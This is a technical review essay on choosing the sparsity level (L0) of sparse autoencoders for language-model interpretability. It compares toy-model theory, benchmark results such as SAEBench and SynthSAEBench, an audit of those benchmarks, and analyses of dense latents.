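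2. If latent $i$ is active and feature $j$ is either absent or already has its own latent active, the tilt does harm, but only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$.
3. If latent $i$ is inactive, nothing changes.

Writing $A$ for the inputs in case 1, the slope of the average error $\mathcal{L}$ at the correct dictionary is

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\varepsilon} = -2\,P(A)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A]$$

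which is negative whenever such inputs occur at all. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, meaning a point where every small change increases the error. Training that starts from it will leave it, as happened in the five-feature experiment.

However, the theorem does not quite single out the true L0. Case 1 arises whenever some input has more than $k$ active features, even if the average input has fewer. In the French and legal example, French is active on 50% of tokens and legal text on 40%, so the average number of active features is 0.9. An SAE that uses one latent per token exceeds this average, but tilting still reduces its reconstruction error. (The proof of the simpler theorem assumes that two features that ever occur together must push the average above one, which this example disproves.) According to the theorem, the safe value of $k$ for a TopK SAE is the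 largest number of features active on any input. The average is the right target only for a design like BatchTopK, which can use two latents on French legal text and none on tokens where neither feature is active.

The experiments also do not match the theorems. According to the formula, blending requires only that two features sometimes occur together. The French and legal features are statistically independent (both are on 20% of the time, which is 50% of 40%), yet blending them still lowers the error. In the BatchTopK experiments, uncorrelated features did not blend at all. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that a negative tilt lowers the error for negatively correlated features. This does not follow from the formula, because both strengths are positive in case 1, so the slope always favors a positive tilt.

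Two differences between the simplified SAE and the trained ones probably explain the mismatch. One is the decoder's offset, $b_{dec}$, which the SAE adds to every reconstruction. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on two independent features. The latent learned one feature correctly, and the offset included the other at a strength of 0.2, the fraction of inputs in which that feature was active. So an offset can supply the average amount of whatever the latents leave out.

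Suppose an SAE leaves out the French feature on 5% of all tokens. The offset makes up for this on average. If the SAE also leaves out French on 5% of the tokens where the legal latent is active, there is no average error left for that latent to correct. If it leaves out French on 8% of them, adding a little French to the legal latent lowers the error, and if it does so on only 2%, subtracting a little lowers it. The sign of the blend would then match the sign of the correlation, as the experiments found.

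The other difference is how the SAE chooses its active latents. TopK is more likely to leave out the French latent when the legal latent is active on the same token, so which features are missing is related to which are active, even if the features themselves are unrelated. BatchTopK ranks latents across the whole batch, so whether it keeps the French latent depends mainly on how strongly that latent activates. If this explanation is right, the experiments support the claim about average L0 for BatchTopK, but TopK SAEs could be affected somewhat more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK separately, but they expect their results to apply to it because the two designs are so similar.

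### Changing L0 during training

An L0 that is too low is also harder to recover from than one that is too high. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on the 50-feature data, moving L0 steadily to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 steps and holding it there for the last 5,000. An SAE that started with an L0 of 20 ended with the correct features, but one that started at 2 still had many wrong latents.

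They think that the blends learned at a low L0 form a local minimum that training cannot easily escape, even after L0 has risen. At a low L0, training pushes the latents into blends because blends reduce the error. No similar pressure holds the latents in place when L0 is too high, so they can move to the correct directions once L0 is lowered.

The experiment does not show that the damage is permanent. The SAE that began at 2 spent almost all of its training below the true L0 and had only 5,000 steps to recover, so a longer run might have repaired more of it. Either way, it is sound advice for someone unsure of the right value to start high and work down, as Makhzani and Frey did for other reasons.

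### Sparsity-reconstruction curves

Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and they count a design as better if it has lower error at the same L0. Gao et al. and Rajamanoharan et al. both relied on such plots, which also make any point along the curve seem like a legitimate choice.

Using the 50-feature data, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared SAEs trained separately at each L0 with the correct dictionary, whose directions they kept fixed while varying the number of active latents. Below an L0 of 11, the correct dictionary has the higher error. A researcher who invented a perfect training method and tested it this way would conclude that it was worse than existing methods and discard it. At an L0 of 1, the trained SAE looks far better than the correct dictionary, although its latents bear almost no relation to the true features.

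The plot does not help much above the true L0 either. The correct dictionary reconstructs everything there, but so do many incorrect ones, so their errors do not show which one is correct.

This is a serious problem for comparisons made at low L0. If the correct value for a language model is in the hundreds, as their sweeps on small Gemma and Llama models suggest, then the design that ranks highest at 32 active latents may be the one that blends features most effectively. Such rankings aren't all necessarily wrong. A design could have lower error because it blends more or because it has found better directions, and we can't tell which from the curve alone.

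Later work found the same conflict between reconstruction and correctness in more realistic artificial data. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) compared five SAE designs on activations generated from 16,384 features with overlapping directions. The true L0 is 34, and many of the features form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be on only if "dog" is. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over, reconstructed the activations best, but their latents matched the true features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs, which train a series of smaller dictionaries nested within the full one, reconstructed poorly but had the best latents overall.

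They then put the same features into fewer dimensions, so that the directions overlapped more. The Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed their inputs better but matched the true features less well. These SAEs were apparently using accidental overlaps between features to lower the error. A low error at a given L0 can therefore be misleading for reasons other than correlation between features.

### Features that overlap

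Perpendicular features are a simplification, because a language model with more features than dimensions cannot have features that are all perpendicular. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that there is no reason to expect an SAE that fails in the easiest case to do better in a harder one. When they let the five features overlap slightly, the blends still followed the correlations, with some added noise. The SAEs were also more fragile. At an L0 of 1.8 the latents were too damaged to analyze, so they had to use 1.9. When they put the 50 features into 40 dimensions, which forces the features to overlap, a measure of similarity between latents still indicated roughly the true L0.

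Their reply works well for the claim that a low L0 does damage, but less well for the claim that the correct L0 gives correct latents, since overlap between features might prevent that at any L0. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. An SAE learns to reconstruct the language model's activations, in which the features are already superimposed, rather than the features themselves. The gap between these two goals depends largely on how much the feature directions overlap, and SAE training cannot change that overlap because the language model fixes it. According to this theory, SAEs fully recover overlapping features only if the features are extremely sparse to begin with. If so, choosing L0 well would reduce the damage but not remove it.

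Features might also not be single directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not examine that possibility, but they say that SAEs fail even if features are single directions.

Another objection is that the theorems show that the correct dictionary is not the best one at a low L0, but not which dictionary training will reach instead. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) ran 200 toy experiments with a sparsity penalty and features that systematically occur together. In theory, the best solution for two such features merges them. None of the 200 SAEs merged features, and none recovered the full dictionary either. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with about ten times too many active latents, and most of their directions were far from any true feature. This resembles the damage that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found above the true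 L0, but it also suggests that the minimum of an SAE's objective can be a poor guide to what the trained SAE will contain.

### An endless list of features

The toy data come from a short, complete list of features. In the comments on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, a reader asked what the goal should be if a language model has almost infinitely many features, each rarer and less important than the last. The reader soon withdrew the question, having confused L0 with dictionary size, but the post's author replied that representing that many features would take a nearly infinite dictionary whatever the L0. L0 is only the number of features active at once, and the author wrote that this number is "hopefully" small and finite for any given input.

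The distinction between L0 and width is correct, but the view also relies on the hope that each token has a definite number of active features. If a token activates a few features strongly and many faintly, that number depends on the threshold for counting a feature as active. The toy data avoid this problem because the program that generates them records which features are on.

The same commenter suspected that extra capacity would go unused or would cause feature absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. The author replied that all the SAEs in the post had 20 latents, so a higher L0 did not give them more features to learn. *Broken Latents*, an earlier post, had explored the separate issue of extra width. A dictionary with more latents than features may contain duplicates, dead latents or invented combinations, such as "red triangle" alongside "red" and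 "triangle". The author did not expect a trade-off between absorption and the correct L0, and said that at any given width, getting L0 right "should always improve things".

### Dictionaries narrower than the list

The main toy experiments use as many latents as features, but real dictionaries almost certainly have fewer latents than features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this case with 25 latents for the 50 features. They reasoned that the SAE should learn the 25 most common features, which have a true L0 of 7.6, compared with 11 for all 50. The latents were cleanest near an L0 of 7.6, but still not clean, because an SAE with too few latents blends features at any L0.

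In this version of the claim, the correct L0 depends on the dictionary's width and training data, and a narrower dictionary should have a lower one. A language model could then have one true L0 and a different best L0 for each SAE trained on it.

Width may also matter more than L0. Chanin and colleagues measured blending in SAEs for Gemma 2 and found that varying L0 from about 5 to 200 made only a minor difference compared with varying the width, although very low values seemed to make BatchTopK SAEs worse. Their measure tracks how far the existing latents shift when an SAE gains 64 new ones. It is designed to detect blends with features that previously had no latent. It could easily miss blends of two features that each have their own latent, which is the kind that low L0 produces in the toy experiments.

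The benchmark with 16,384 features is a harder test of whether a correct L0 exists, because it combines overlapping features with narrow dictionaries of 4,096 latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs at L0 values from 15 to 45 and measured how well each latent detected its best-matching feature using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect detector. The highest score for any design at any L0 was about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on labelled examples of the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974, so the activations contained the information needed to detect those features. An L0 of about 25 seemed to suit most designs, which is below the true value of 34, as one would expect for a narrow dictionary.

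They do not consider the narrow width an unfair handicap, since SAEs for language models face the same one, and they conclude that SAE designs and training methods need to improve. But the benchmark also weakens the idea of a single correct L0. Raising L0 increased recall and reduced precision, and no L0 brought both close to perfect. This lends some support to *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which treats the level of sparsity as a choice made for interpretability, not a fact about the model. Even though the data have a known true L0, someone who wants to catch every occurrence of a feature would pick a higher L0 on this benchmark than someone who wants few false alarms.

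## The view that the right level depends on the use

Someone using an SAE may care about more than missed features and false alarms. One person might want latents that are easy to label, another a detector for toxic comments, and a third a way to change one fact in a model without disturbing others. If these jobs work best at different values of L0, the right level depends on the job. Karvonen and colleagues reach this conclusion in SAEBench, where no single L0 was best for everything.

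They trained SAEs of seven designs on the middle layers of two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents. For each combination, they targeted L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. Designs that control L0 only through a penalty missed these targets somewhat, and the measured values reached about 1,000. Every SAE saw the same text in the same order, so the scores cannot differ because of the data.

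### The eight measures in SAEBench

Two of the measures need no labelled concepts. Loss recovered tests how well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activation. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as it did with the real activation, and 0 means it predicts no better than with the activation set to zero. Automated interpretability tests how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a written description.

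Sparse probing tests whether one or a few latents can predict a label such as a person's profession or the language of a text. It covers 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets. The absorption measure tracks how often a general latent fails to activate because a more specific one represents its content instead.

The other measures involve changing latents and observing the effect:

- For unlearning, Karvonen and colleagues find latents that fire often on biology text but rarely on Wikipedia text, and force them to negative values whenever they fire. A good SAE makes the model fail questions about dangerous biology while it keeps 99% of its correct answers on unrelated subjects.
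- RAVEL tests whether one attribute can change without the others. Copying certain latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan but still expect Parisians to speak French. The score averages the success of the intended change and the preservation of everything else.
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to tell professors from nurses using only male professors and female nurses, so it relies partly on gender. Zeroing the latents most associated with gender should make it more accurate on a balanced set of people.
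- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several professions. Zeroing the latents for "dentist" should damage the dentist classifier and leave the others alone.

The SCR score is the share of lost accuracy that zeroing latents recovers. Suppose the biased classifier is 65% accurate on balanced data, a classifier trained on profession alone is 95% accurate, and zeroing the gender latents raises the biased classifier's accuracy to 80%. The score is then (80 − 65) / (95 − 65), or 0.5. For TPP, if the dentist classifier loses 12 percentage points and the others lose 2 on average, the score is 0.12 − 0.02, or 0.10. The main SAEBench results for both measures come from zeroing 20 latents.

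| Measure | L0 with the best scores |
|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | often low |
| Sparse probing | sometimes middling, with small differences |
| SCR | sometimes middling |
| Loss recovered | high |
| Absorption | high |
| RAVEL | above 400 |
| TPP | above 400, with an especially strong preference |
| Unlearning | no preference reported |

Karvonen and colleagues did not expect the results for RAVEL and TPP, and suggest that a very sparse code forces several concepts into each active latent, which makes the concepts harder to separate.

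For anyone who needs a single setting, they recommend an L0 of 50 to 150 as a reasonable compromise. They chose this range by looking at how each score changed with L0 rather than calculating it. They think any formula for combining the measures would need arbitrary weights, because users have different priorities and the measures differ in scale and noise. That is a fair reason to avoid a formula, but the compromise still depends on an unstated weighting, and someone who only wants to edit facts has no obvious reason to adopt it.

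The best sparsity level also depends on the design of the SAE. Among the SAEs with 65,000 latents, ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 did best at single-latent probing, although ReLU was the weakest design on most other measures. Matryoshka SAEs led on five of the eight measures at an L0 of 40 to 200, but often lost their lead above 200.

### Probes and ablations on GPT-2 small

A year earlier, Gao and colleagues had found a similar conflict in GPT-2 small. Raising $k$ made latents harder to explain with token patterns but improved two other measures until $k$ became very large.

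The first measure used 61 classification tasks, including sentiment and language identification. For each task, it took the best result among one-variable classifiers, each trained on a single latent. As $k$ rose, scores improved and then got worse.

The second measured how narrowly each latent affects the model's output. At a given token they zeroed the active latents one at a time and recorded how the score of every word in the vocabulary changed, at that position and the ones after it. They summarized these changes with the ratio

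$$\left(\frac{\|v\|_1}{\|v\|_2}\right)^2$$

where $v$ is the list of changes. If five entries change by the same amount and the rest stay still, the ratio is exactly 5, so it works as an effective count of the affected words. For SAE latents it came to 10 to 14% of all the entries, compared with 60% for single entries of the activation vector. SAEs with a larger $k$ had latents with narrower effects.

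Both measures were worse at a $k$ of 512, where many latents are dense. Gao and colleagues found that every trend with $k$ breaks down as it approaches 768, the number of entries in GPT-2's activation vector. This sets an upper limit on useful values of L0 for any purpose, but it is unclear where the limit lies in other models. If it scales with the size of the activation vector, a $k$ of 512 in GPT-2 corresponds to an L0 of about 1,536 in Gemma-2-2B, whose vectors have 2,304 entries. None of the SAEs in SAEBench had an L0 near 1,536, so the benchmark's results favoring values above 400 need not conflict with the breakdown in GPT-2.

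### Probing with 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested concept detection much more thoroughly. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification datasets, covering questions such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Most of their results are for Gemma-2-9B, with SAEs from Gemma Scope.

For each dataset, they ran the texts through the model and took the activation at the last token, where information from the whole text is available. They encoded it with the SAE, chose the $k$ latents (usually 16 or 128) whose average activity differed most between "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on them. This $k$ is unrelated to the $k$ of a TopK SAE. They scored each classifier by the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example.

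One study compared SAEs of different widths and L0 values before its main experiments. Width hardly mattered, but a higher L0 gave better classifiers. The researchers therefore used the SAE with the highest available L0 at each width for most later experiments, and they list the poor results of sparser SAEs among the weaknesses they found.

Kantamneni and colleagues' main experiments tested whether SAEs help someone who already has other methods. For each of 113 datasets, they took five standard methods, such as logistic regression on the raw activation, chose the one that did best on validation data, and measured it on fresh test data. They then repeated the choice with SAE classifiers added to the options. With plenty of balanced data, an SAE classifier was chosen on 14 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAEs did not help when data were scarce or unbalanced either.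 In direct comparisons, SAEs also did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong or when the test texts differed from the training texts.

This complicates the idea of matching L0 to the use, because the best way to detect a known concept may be a classifier on the raw activation, without a sparse dictionary. A careless choice of L0 is also an unlikely explanation for the poor results, since most of the comparisons used the densest SAEs available, though even those may have been sparser than ideal.

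A label can be good enough for browsing but a poor guide to what the latent will detect. In one failure, a latent with the readable description "mentions of living rooms" scored 0.99 at identifying English sentences that contained the phrase. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations because it did not fire on the French phrase. The latent's SAE had an L0 of 114, which is within the range that SAEBench recommends.

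### An audit of the measures

The case for use-dependent sparsity depends on the reliability of the measures that give conflicting results. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited five of them, along with a version of the 113-dataset test that had since been added to SAEBench. Chanin had a stake in both views, having worked on SAEBench and co-written an argument with Garriga-Alonso that L0 has one correct value. The audit left out the absorption measure, which diagnoses a specific fault, and the unlearning measure, which needs a chat model.

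The first test was to score the same SAE five times with different random seeds. Any variation had to come from the measure itself.

The second test was based on the assumption that a good measure should improve as an SAE trains. Chanin trained BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with $k$ at 50 and 100, and scored each one 28 times over 1.5 billion tokens of training.

For the third test, Chanin trained 35 SAEs of five designs, with L0 values from 15 to 45, on the artificial data with 16,384 known features. A good measure should rank these SAEs in roughly the same order as a direct comparison with the true features. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with how well the latents' directions match the true ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so they could not be included.

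| Measure | Variation between reruns | As training proceeds | Agreement with known features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets | 0.2% | improves | tested through similar artificial tasks |
| Sparse probing, original version | 0.3 to 1.2% | improves | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| RAVEL, average score | 0.2% | improves | no test possible |
| Automated interpretability | 0.5% | improves | no test possible |
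| SCR, 10 latents zeroed | 4.4% | worsens in both BatchTopK SAEs | 0.65 |
| TPP, 10 latents zeroed | 39% | improves slightly | −0.03 |

TPP did badly on almost everything. When Chanin zeroed 20 latents, as in the main SAEBench results, the score averaged 0.045 over the five reruns. By Chanin's rule for comparing two single runs, two SAEs would have to differ by about 0.063 for the difference to be meaningful, which is more than the average score itself. With 50 or more latents zeroed, TPP got worse during training in all four SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues had earlier found that SAEs trained on a language model with random weights scored higher on TPP than SAEs for the trained model. They reasonably warned against comparing TPP scores across models, but the result is still strange for a measure of how well concepts are separated.

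SCR is less reliable than it looks in the table. A dictionary built from the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents zeroed, the correlation with the known features became −0.64, so better SAEs tended to get lower scores. Even with 10 zeroed, the correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin changed how often or how strongly the artificial features were active. Those last figures are rough because they come from only five trained SAEs per version. Chanin advises against using either SCR or TPP.

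The 113-dataset test performed best. Differences among the four SAEs in the training experiment were five to seven times as large as the test's noise, compared with only 1.8 times for automated interpretability. Chanin attributes this to the larger number of datasets and a more careful method of fitting the classifiers. But the test still did not reliably separate close variants of one design.

### The optima that remain

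Removing TPP and SCR eliminates the strongest evidence for a high L0 and one of the two results supporting a middling L0. Automated interpretability scores are still best at a low L0, and RAVEL scores are still best at an L0 above 400. After the audit, the best L0 therefore still differs between uses, but fewer results support this.

RAVEL is now the main evidence that some uses need a very high L0. Its average score was stable and improved with training. It was also one of only seven scores out of 34 that differed reliably among four close variants of the Matryoshka design.

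The way Karvonen and colleagues run RAVEL may itself favor a high L0. For SCR and TPP, they add back whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, so that only the chosen latents change. For RAVEL, they leave it out because including it lowered the scores. A sparse SAE therefore gives the model a less accurate reconstruction of the activations for "Paris", and RAVEL may favor L0 values above 400 partly because reconstruction is better there.

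Automated interpretability scores are higher at a low L0, but this result has weaker support because the measure separates SAEs poorly and nobody has checked it against known features.

Probing has the best support, but it barely penalizes latents that fire weakly on irrelevant tokens, because a classifier can set its own threshold for each latent. In the artificial data, probing scores tracked the match in direction more closely than whether latents fired at the right times. A person reading the latents on a token has no such threshold to filter out false alarms, so an L0 that works for a classifier may be too high for a person.

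Probing also doesn't use the decoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE, so each latent added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Probing scores and the automated interpretability score stayed the same to within noise, while RAVEL fell from 0.70 to 0.29. A good probing score is evidence that latents fire usefully, but it doesn't measure whether they would be safe to edit with.

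The recommended range of 50 to 150 is still uncertain. On the 113-dataset test, SAEs for Gemma-2-2B do best near an L0 of 200, so the range looks a little low for detection. The audit did not settle this, because its SAEs for language models had a $k$ of only 50 or 100.

### One cause or several

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso explain the same poor results at low L0 differently. In their view, a low L0 makes latents blend correlated features, which makes them worse for detection, editing and steering alike. If so, these uses would all suffer from the same problem and would not need different levels of sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues offer a similar explanation for RAVEL and TPP.

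The reply can also explain the automated interpretability results, since a blend may be easy to describe. It explains RAVEL less well, because a single cause should not put one optimum at an L0 near 200 and another above 400. However, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others at the same time. In their BatchTopK SAE for Gemma-2-2B, some latents seemed cleaner at an L0 of 750 than at 200, while others seemed more mixed. Two tests that rely on different latents could then peak at different values, but the correct level would be a range, and the use would still help decide where in that range to be.

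Scores can also diverge for reasons that have little to do with sparsity. In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) briefly trained finished SAEs further to preserve the language model's predictions. In ReLU SAEs, this raised the scores for sparse probing and RAVEL but lowered the score for SCR. A disagreement between two measures therefore does not by itself show that the tasks they represent need different values of L0.

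A low L0 could harm probing in two ways. The dictionary might contain a clean latent for a concept, but one too weak to be among the active latents on some tokens, so the classifier doesn't receive it there. L0 would then only determine how many of a good dictionary's latents are active on each token, and the right level could reasonably vary with the use. Alternatively, the latent might be a blend of concepts, which would be a problem for every use.

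The probes on GPT-2 small weakly suggest that the latents themselves are worse at low $k$, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso would predict. Gao and colleagues trained the probes on each latent's value before TopK sets the smaller ones to zero, so even latents that TopK would remove could help. Scores nevertheless improved as $k$ rose from low values, though Gao and colleagues describe them as quite noisy. A much stronger test would be to train probes for the 113 datasets on values from before and after TopK, using SAEs at many levels of L0. The disadvantage of sparse SAEs should disappear with the earlier values if missing latents cause it, and remain if the dictionary does.

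Artificial data could also help. In the audit, latents matched the true directions equally well or better as L0 rose from 15 to 45. They mostly fired less accurately, except in Matryoshka SAEs, where accuracy peaked at an L0 of around 25 to 30. No single L0 was best on both measures, which favors the view that the right level depends on the use. But these SAEs had a quarter as many latents as there were features, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect narrow dictionaries to blend some features at any L0. Repeating the experiment with 16,384 latents would test their position more fairly. If both measures then peaked at the true L0 of 34, the conflict between them would have come from the narrow dictionary.

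Separating the L0 used in training from the L0 used afterwards would also help. Gao and colleagues found that a TopK SAE still gives reasonable reconstructions when it runs with fewer active latents than it had in training. Someone could train an SAE at an L0 of 200, keep only the 32 strongest latents on each token, and compare its readability with that of an SAE trained at 32. If the first were as readable, a low L0 could be set when showing latents to a reader instead of in training, and the same dictionary could serve the other uses at its full 200.

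## The view that an average count is the wrong thing to set

The three views so far disagree about which L0 is best, but all of them treat L0 as the quantity to choose. On a fourth view, it is the wrong quantity to set, because very different dictionaries can have the same L0. L0 is the number of active latents, averaged over tokens, so setting it doesn't control how that number varies between tokens or how often each latent fires. Some tokens may need many more active latents than others, and some latents may need to fire far more often than others.

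A few frequently active latents can change L0 a great deal. Suppose a dictionary has 32,768 latents and an L0 of 32, and 30 of those latents each fire on 30% of tokens. Those 30 are less than 0.1% of the latents, but they add 30 × 0.3 = 9 to L0, which is 28% of all activations. An average of 23 of the other latents are active per token. A dictionary without the 30 frequent latents could therefore have an L0 of 23 even if its other latents fired exactly as often.

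*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) defines a latent as dense if it is active on more than 10% of tokens. The paper studies Gemma Scope dictionaries of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2 2B. Its figures for the model's last layer imply about 105 dense latents, which together must add more than 10 to L0. The share of dense latents is stable through the middle layers and rises in the last two, so at the same L0, the other latents make up less of the count in those layers than in the middle ones.

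### The suspicion that dense latents are artefacts

Many researchers suspected that dense latents were by-products of SAE training. If they were, the inflated count would be a fault to repair rather than an objection to L0. Dense latents are hard to interpret from the text they fire on, as Bloom found in GPT-2, and they appear even in designs meant to be sparse. Sun and colleagues cite the JumpReLU paper among the reports of latents that fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. Rajamanoharan, who led that paper, later worked on removing such latents with an extra penalty, but also co-authored the paper by Sun and colleagues, which argues against such penalties.

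There was already some evidence that dense latents can represent information a model could plausibly use. The densest ones that Gao and colleagues found in GPT-2 small followed position or repetition.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the training procedure produces dense latents by itself. They trained a TopK SAE on activations from the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace that its dense latents span, and set that part of every activation to zero. Then they trained a new SAE on what remained. If training alone produced dense latents, the new SAE should have had them too, but it had almost none. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of sparser latents, and the retrained SAE still had many dense latents. The results were the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. The number of dense latents settled within about 100,000 steps, and longer training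 did not change it.

This rules out the simplest version of the suspicion. But the control matched the number of latents removed, not the amount of variance, so an SAE could still be using dense latents to reconstruct the few directions along which activations vary most. Gao and colleagues suspected this of the dense latents they saw at a $k$ of 512. Sun and colleagues checked this too and found that it is only a small part of the explanation. One pair of latents lay mostly along the direction of greatest variance, but the other dense latents had little of their length in the five directions of greatest variance.

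### Opposite pairs

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. For each latent $i$, Sun and colleagues looked for the latent $j$ that gives the largest product of two similarities:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

Here $e$ is a latent's encoder direction and $d$ its decoder direction. If two latents have nearly opposite encoder directions and nearly opposite decoder directions, each cosine is close to −1 and the product is close to 1. Two near-duplicate latents would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues found none. Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU SAEs, and for both GPT-2 and Gemma.

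The pairs make sense if the model stores a quantity that can lie on either side of a midpoint. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so the SAE needs one latent for each side. If each fires on 45% of tokens, the pair adds 0.9 to L0 to represent a single number. A single latent that could take negative values would use one fewer dictionary entry, but it would fire on 90% of tokens and leave L0 unchanged.

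### Six classes of dense latents

Sun and colleagues used automated tests to sort the dense latents. The tests' cutoffs are partly a matter of judgement, and a few latents passed more than one test.

| Class | Test | How readable |
|---|---|---|
| Position | correlation above 0.4, in either direction, with distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | clear |
| Alphabet | at least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first letter | clear from its effect on the output |
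| Meaningful word | a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing with a score (AUC) above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance | fairly clear |
| Context-binding | steering shifts the topic as expected in over 75% of the cases where it changes the topic | only within one text |
| Nullspace | over 0.2 of the encoder direction lies where the output hardly responds | unclear from the text, though some affect the model's certainty |
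| Principal component | cosine above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | unclear |

Sun and colleagues looked for position latents by comparing the amount of each latent's direction in the activation with the distance from the last period, the last line break and the start of the text, over 5,000 passages of 1,024 tokens. Some groups of latents tracked these distances clearly more closely than the rest. Latents that track position in a sentence or paragraph appear mainly before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole text appear throughout. The paragraph latents did not respond to artificial line breaks as they did to real paragraph breaks, so they seem to track paragraphs and not just formatting. Every token has a position, and predicting a period, for example, depends on it, so it is hard to see how a faithful position latent could be sparse.

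Sun and colleagues found 114 alphabet latents in the last layer, which concern the first letter of the next token. Of these, 21 were dense. One dense latent fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. The others tend to be more specific, such as one for words beginning with "br" that fires on only 0.6% of tokens. Latents of the same kind can therefore fall on either side of the 10% cutoff for density, which is convenient but not a natural boundary.

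The nullspace latents are harder to recognize because their effect is indirect. At the end of a language model, a matrix turns the activation into a score for every possible next token, and some directions in the activation hardly affect these scores. In the last layer, fewer than 1 in 200 latents are strongly aligned with the ten weakest directions, but three quarters of those are dense, and these dense ones make up 40% of all the dense latents in that layer. Removing one pair of opposite latents lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, making them more certain.

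The effect probably comes from RMSNorm, a step that divides the activation by its overall size before the scores are computed. A large component in a direction that has no other effect increases the divisor, which shrinks the other components and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues held the divisor fixed, removing the pair had a substantially smaller effect, as expected if RMSNorm is responsible. Other nullspace latents had a negligible effect on entropy, and their role is unknown.

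Context-binding latents are a more serious problem for interpretability, because their meaning seems to change from text to text. One pair in layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model towards one latent or the other and asked a second language model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. The second model was undecided in 4% of cases when the examples came from the same passage, and in 71% when they came from other passages. These results fit better with the latents being something like placeholders for the current topic, though they might represent something abstract that nobody has put into words. If they are placeholders, no fixed label would be right, however rarely the latents fired.

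The six classes together cover fewer than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues think that some of the rest may be noisy mixtures of sparse features, and that others may be combinations of true dense features, because latents that are almost always active together can divide the same subspace among themselves in many ways. The researchers classified latents from only one dictionary size and one sparsity level per layer. Their results show that many dense latents have a function, but not how many a good dictionary should have.

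### One threshold for every latent

A BatchTopK SAE ends up with a single threshold for all its latents, and raising L0 lowers that threshold. This causes trouble if features differ in strength. Suppose one latent reads about 10 when its feature is present and up to 3, from interference, when it is absent. A weaker latent reads about 2 when its feature is present and up to 1 when it is absent. At a common threshold of 5, the first latent works and the second never fires. At 1.5, the second works but the first also fires on interference. No common threshold suits both, because it would have to be above 3 and below 2. Separate thresholds of 5 and 1.5 would solve the problem. (An encoder offset can imitate a separate threshold, but it also shifts the activation that the decoder uses.)

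The same L0 can therefore be too high for one latent and too low for another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs of this in BatchTopK SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They projected training activations onto the latents' decoder directions and plotted a histogram of the results. A latent that mixes positive and negative amounts of many features should overlap a little with almost any activation, so more mixing should widen the peak around zero.

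The peak was wide at an L0 of 10 and at 2,000, and much narrower at 200. At 750 it was narrower still, but a large hump appeared at projections above 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore suspected that some latents were cleaner at 750 and others more mixed. Their reading is reasonable, but a histogram of all the latents together can't confirm it. Plotting each latent separately would show whether the narrow peak and the hump come from different latents.

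The comparison with JumpReLU also supports this view. At low L0, JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs behaved alike, and both did badly at detecting labelled concepts. At high L0, JumpReLU SAEs did much better, and their decoder directions stayed more distinct from one another. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is partly because JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. As L0 rises, a latent that already has a suitable threshold can keep it, while a shared threshold has to fall for every latent. The two designs are also trained differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the thresholds. A cleaner test would be to fit a separate threshold to each latent of a trained BatchTopK SAE and repeat the detection tests.

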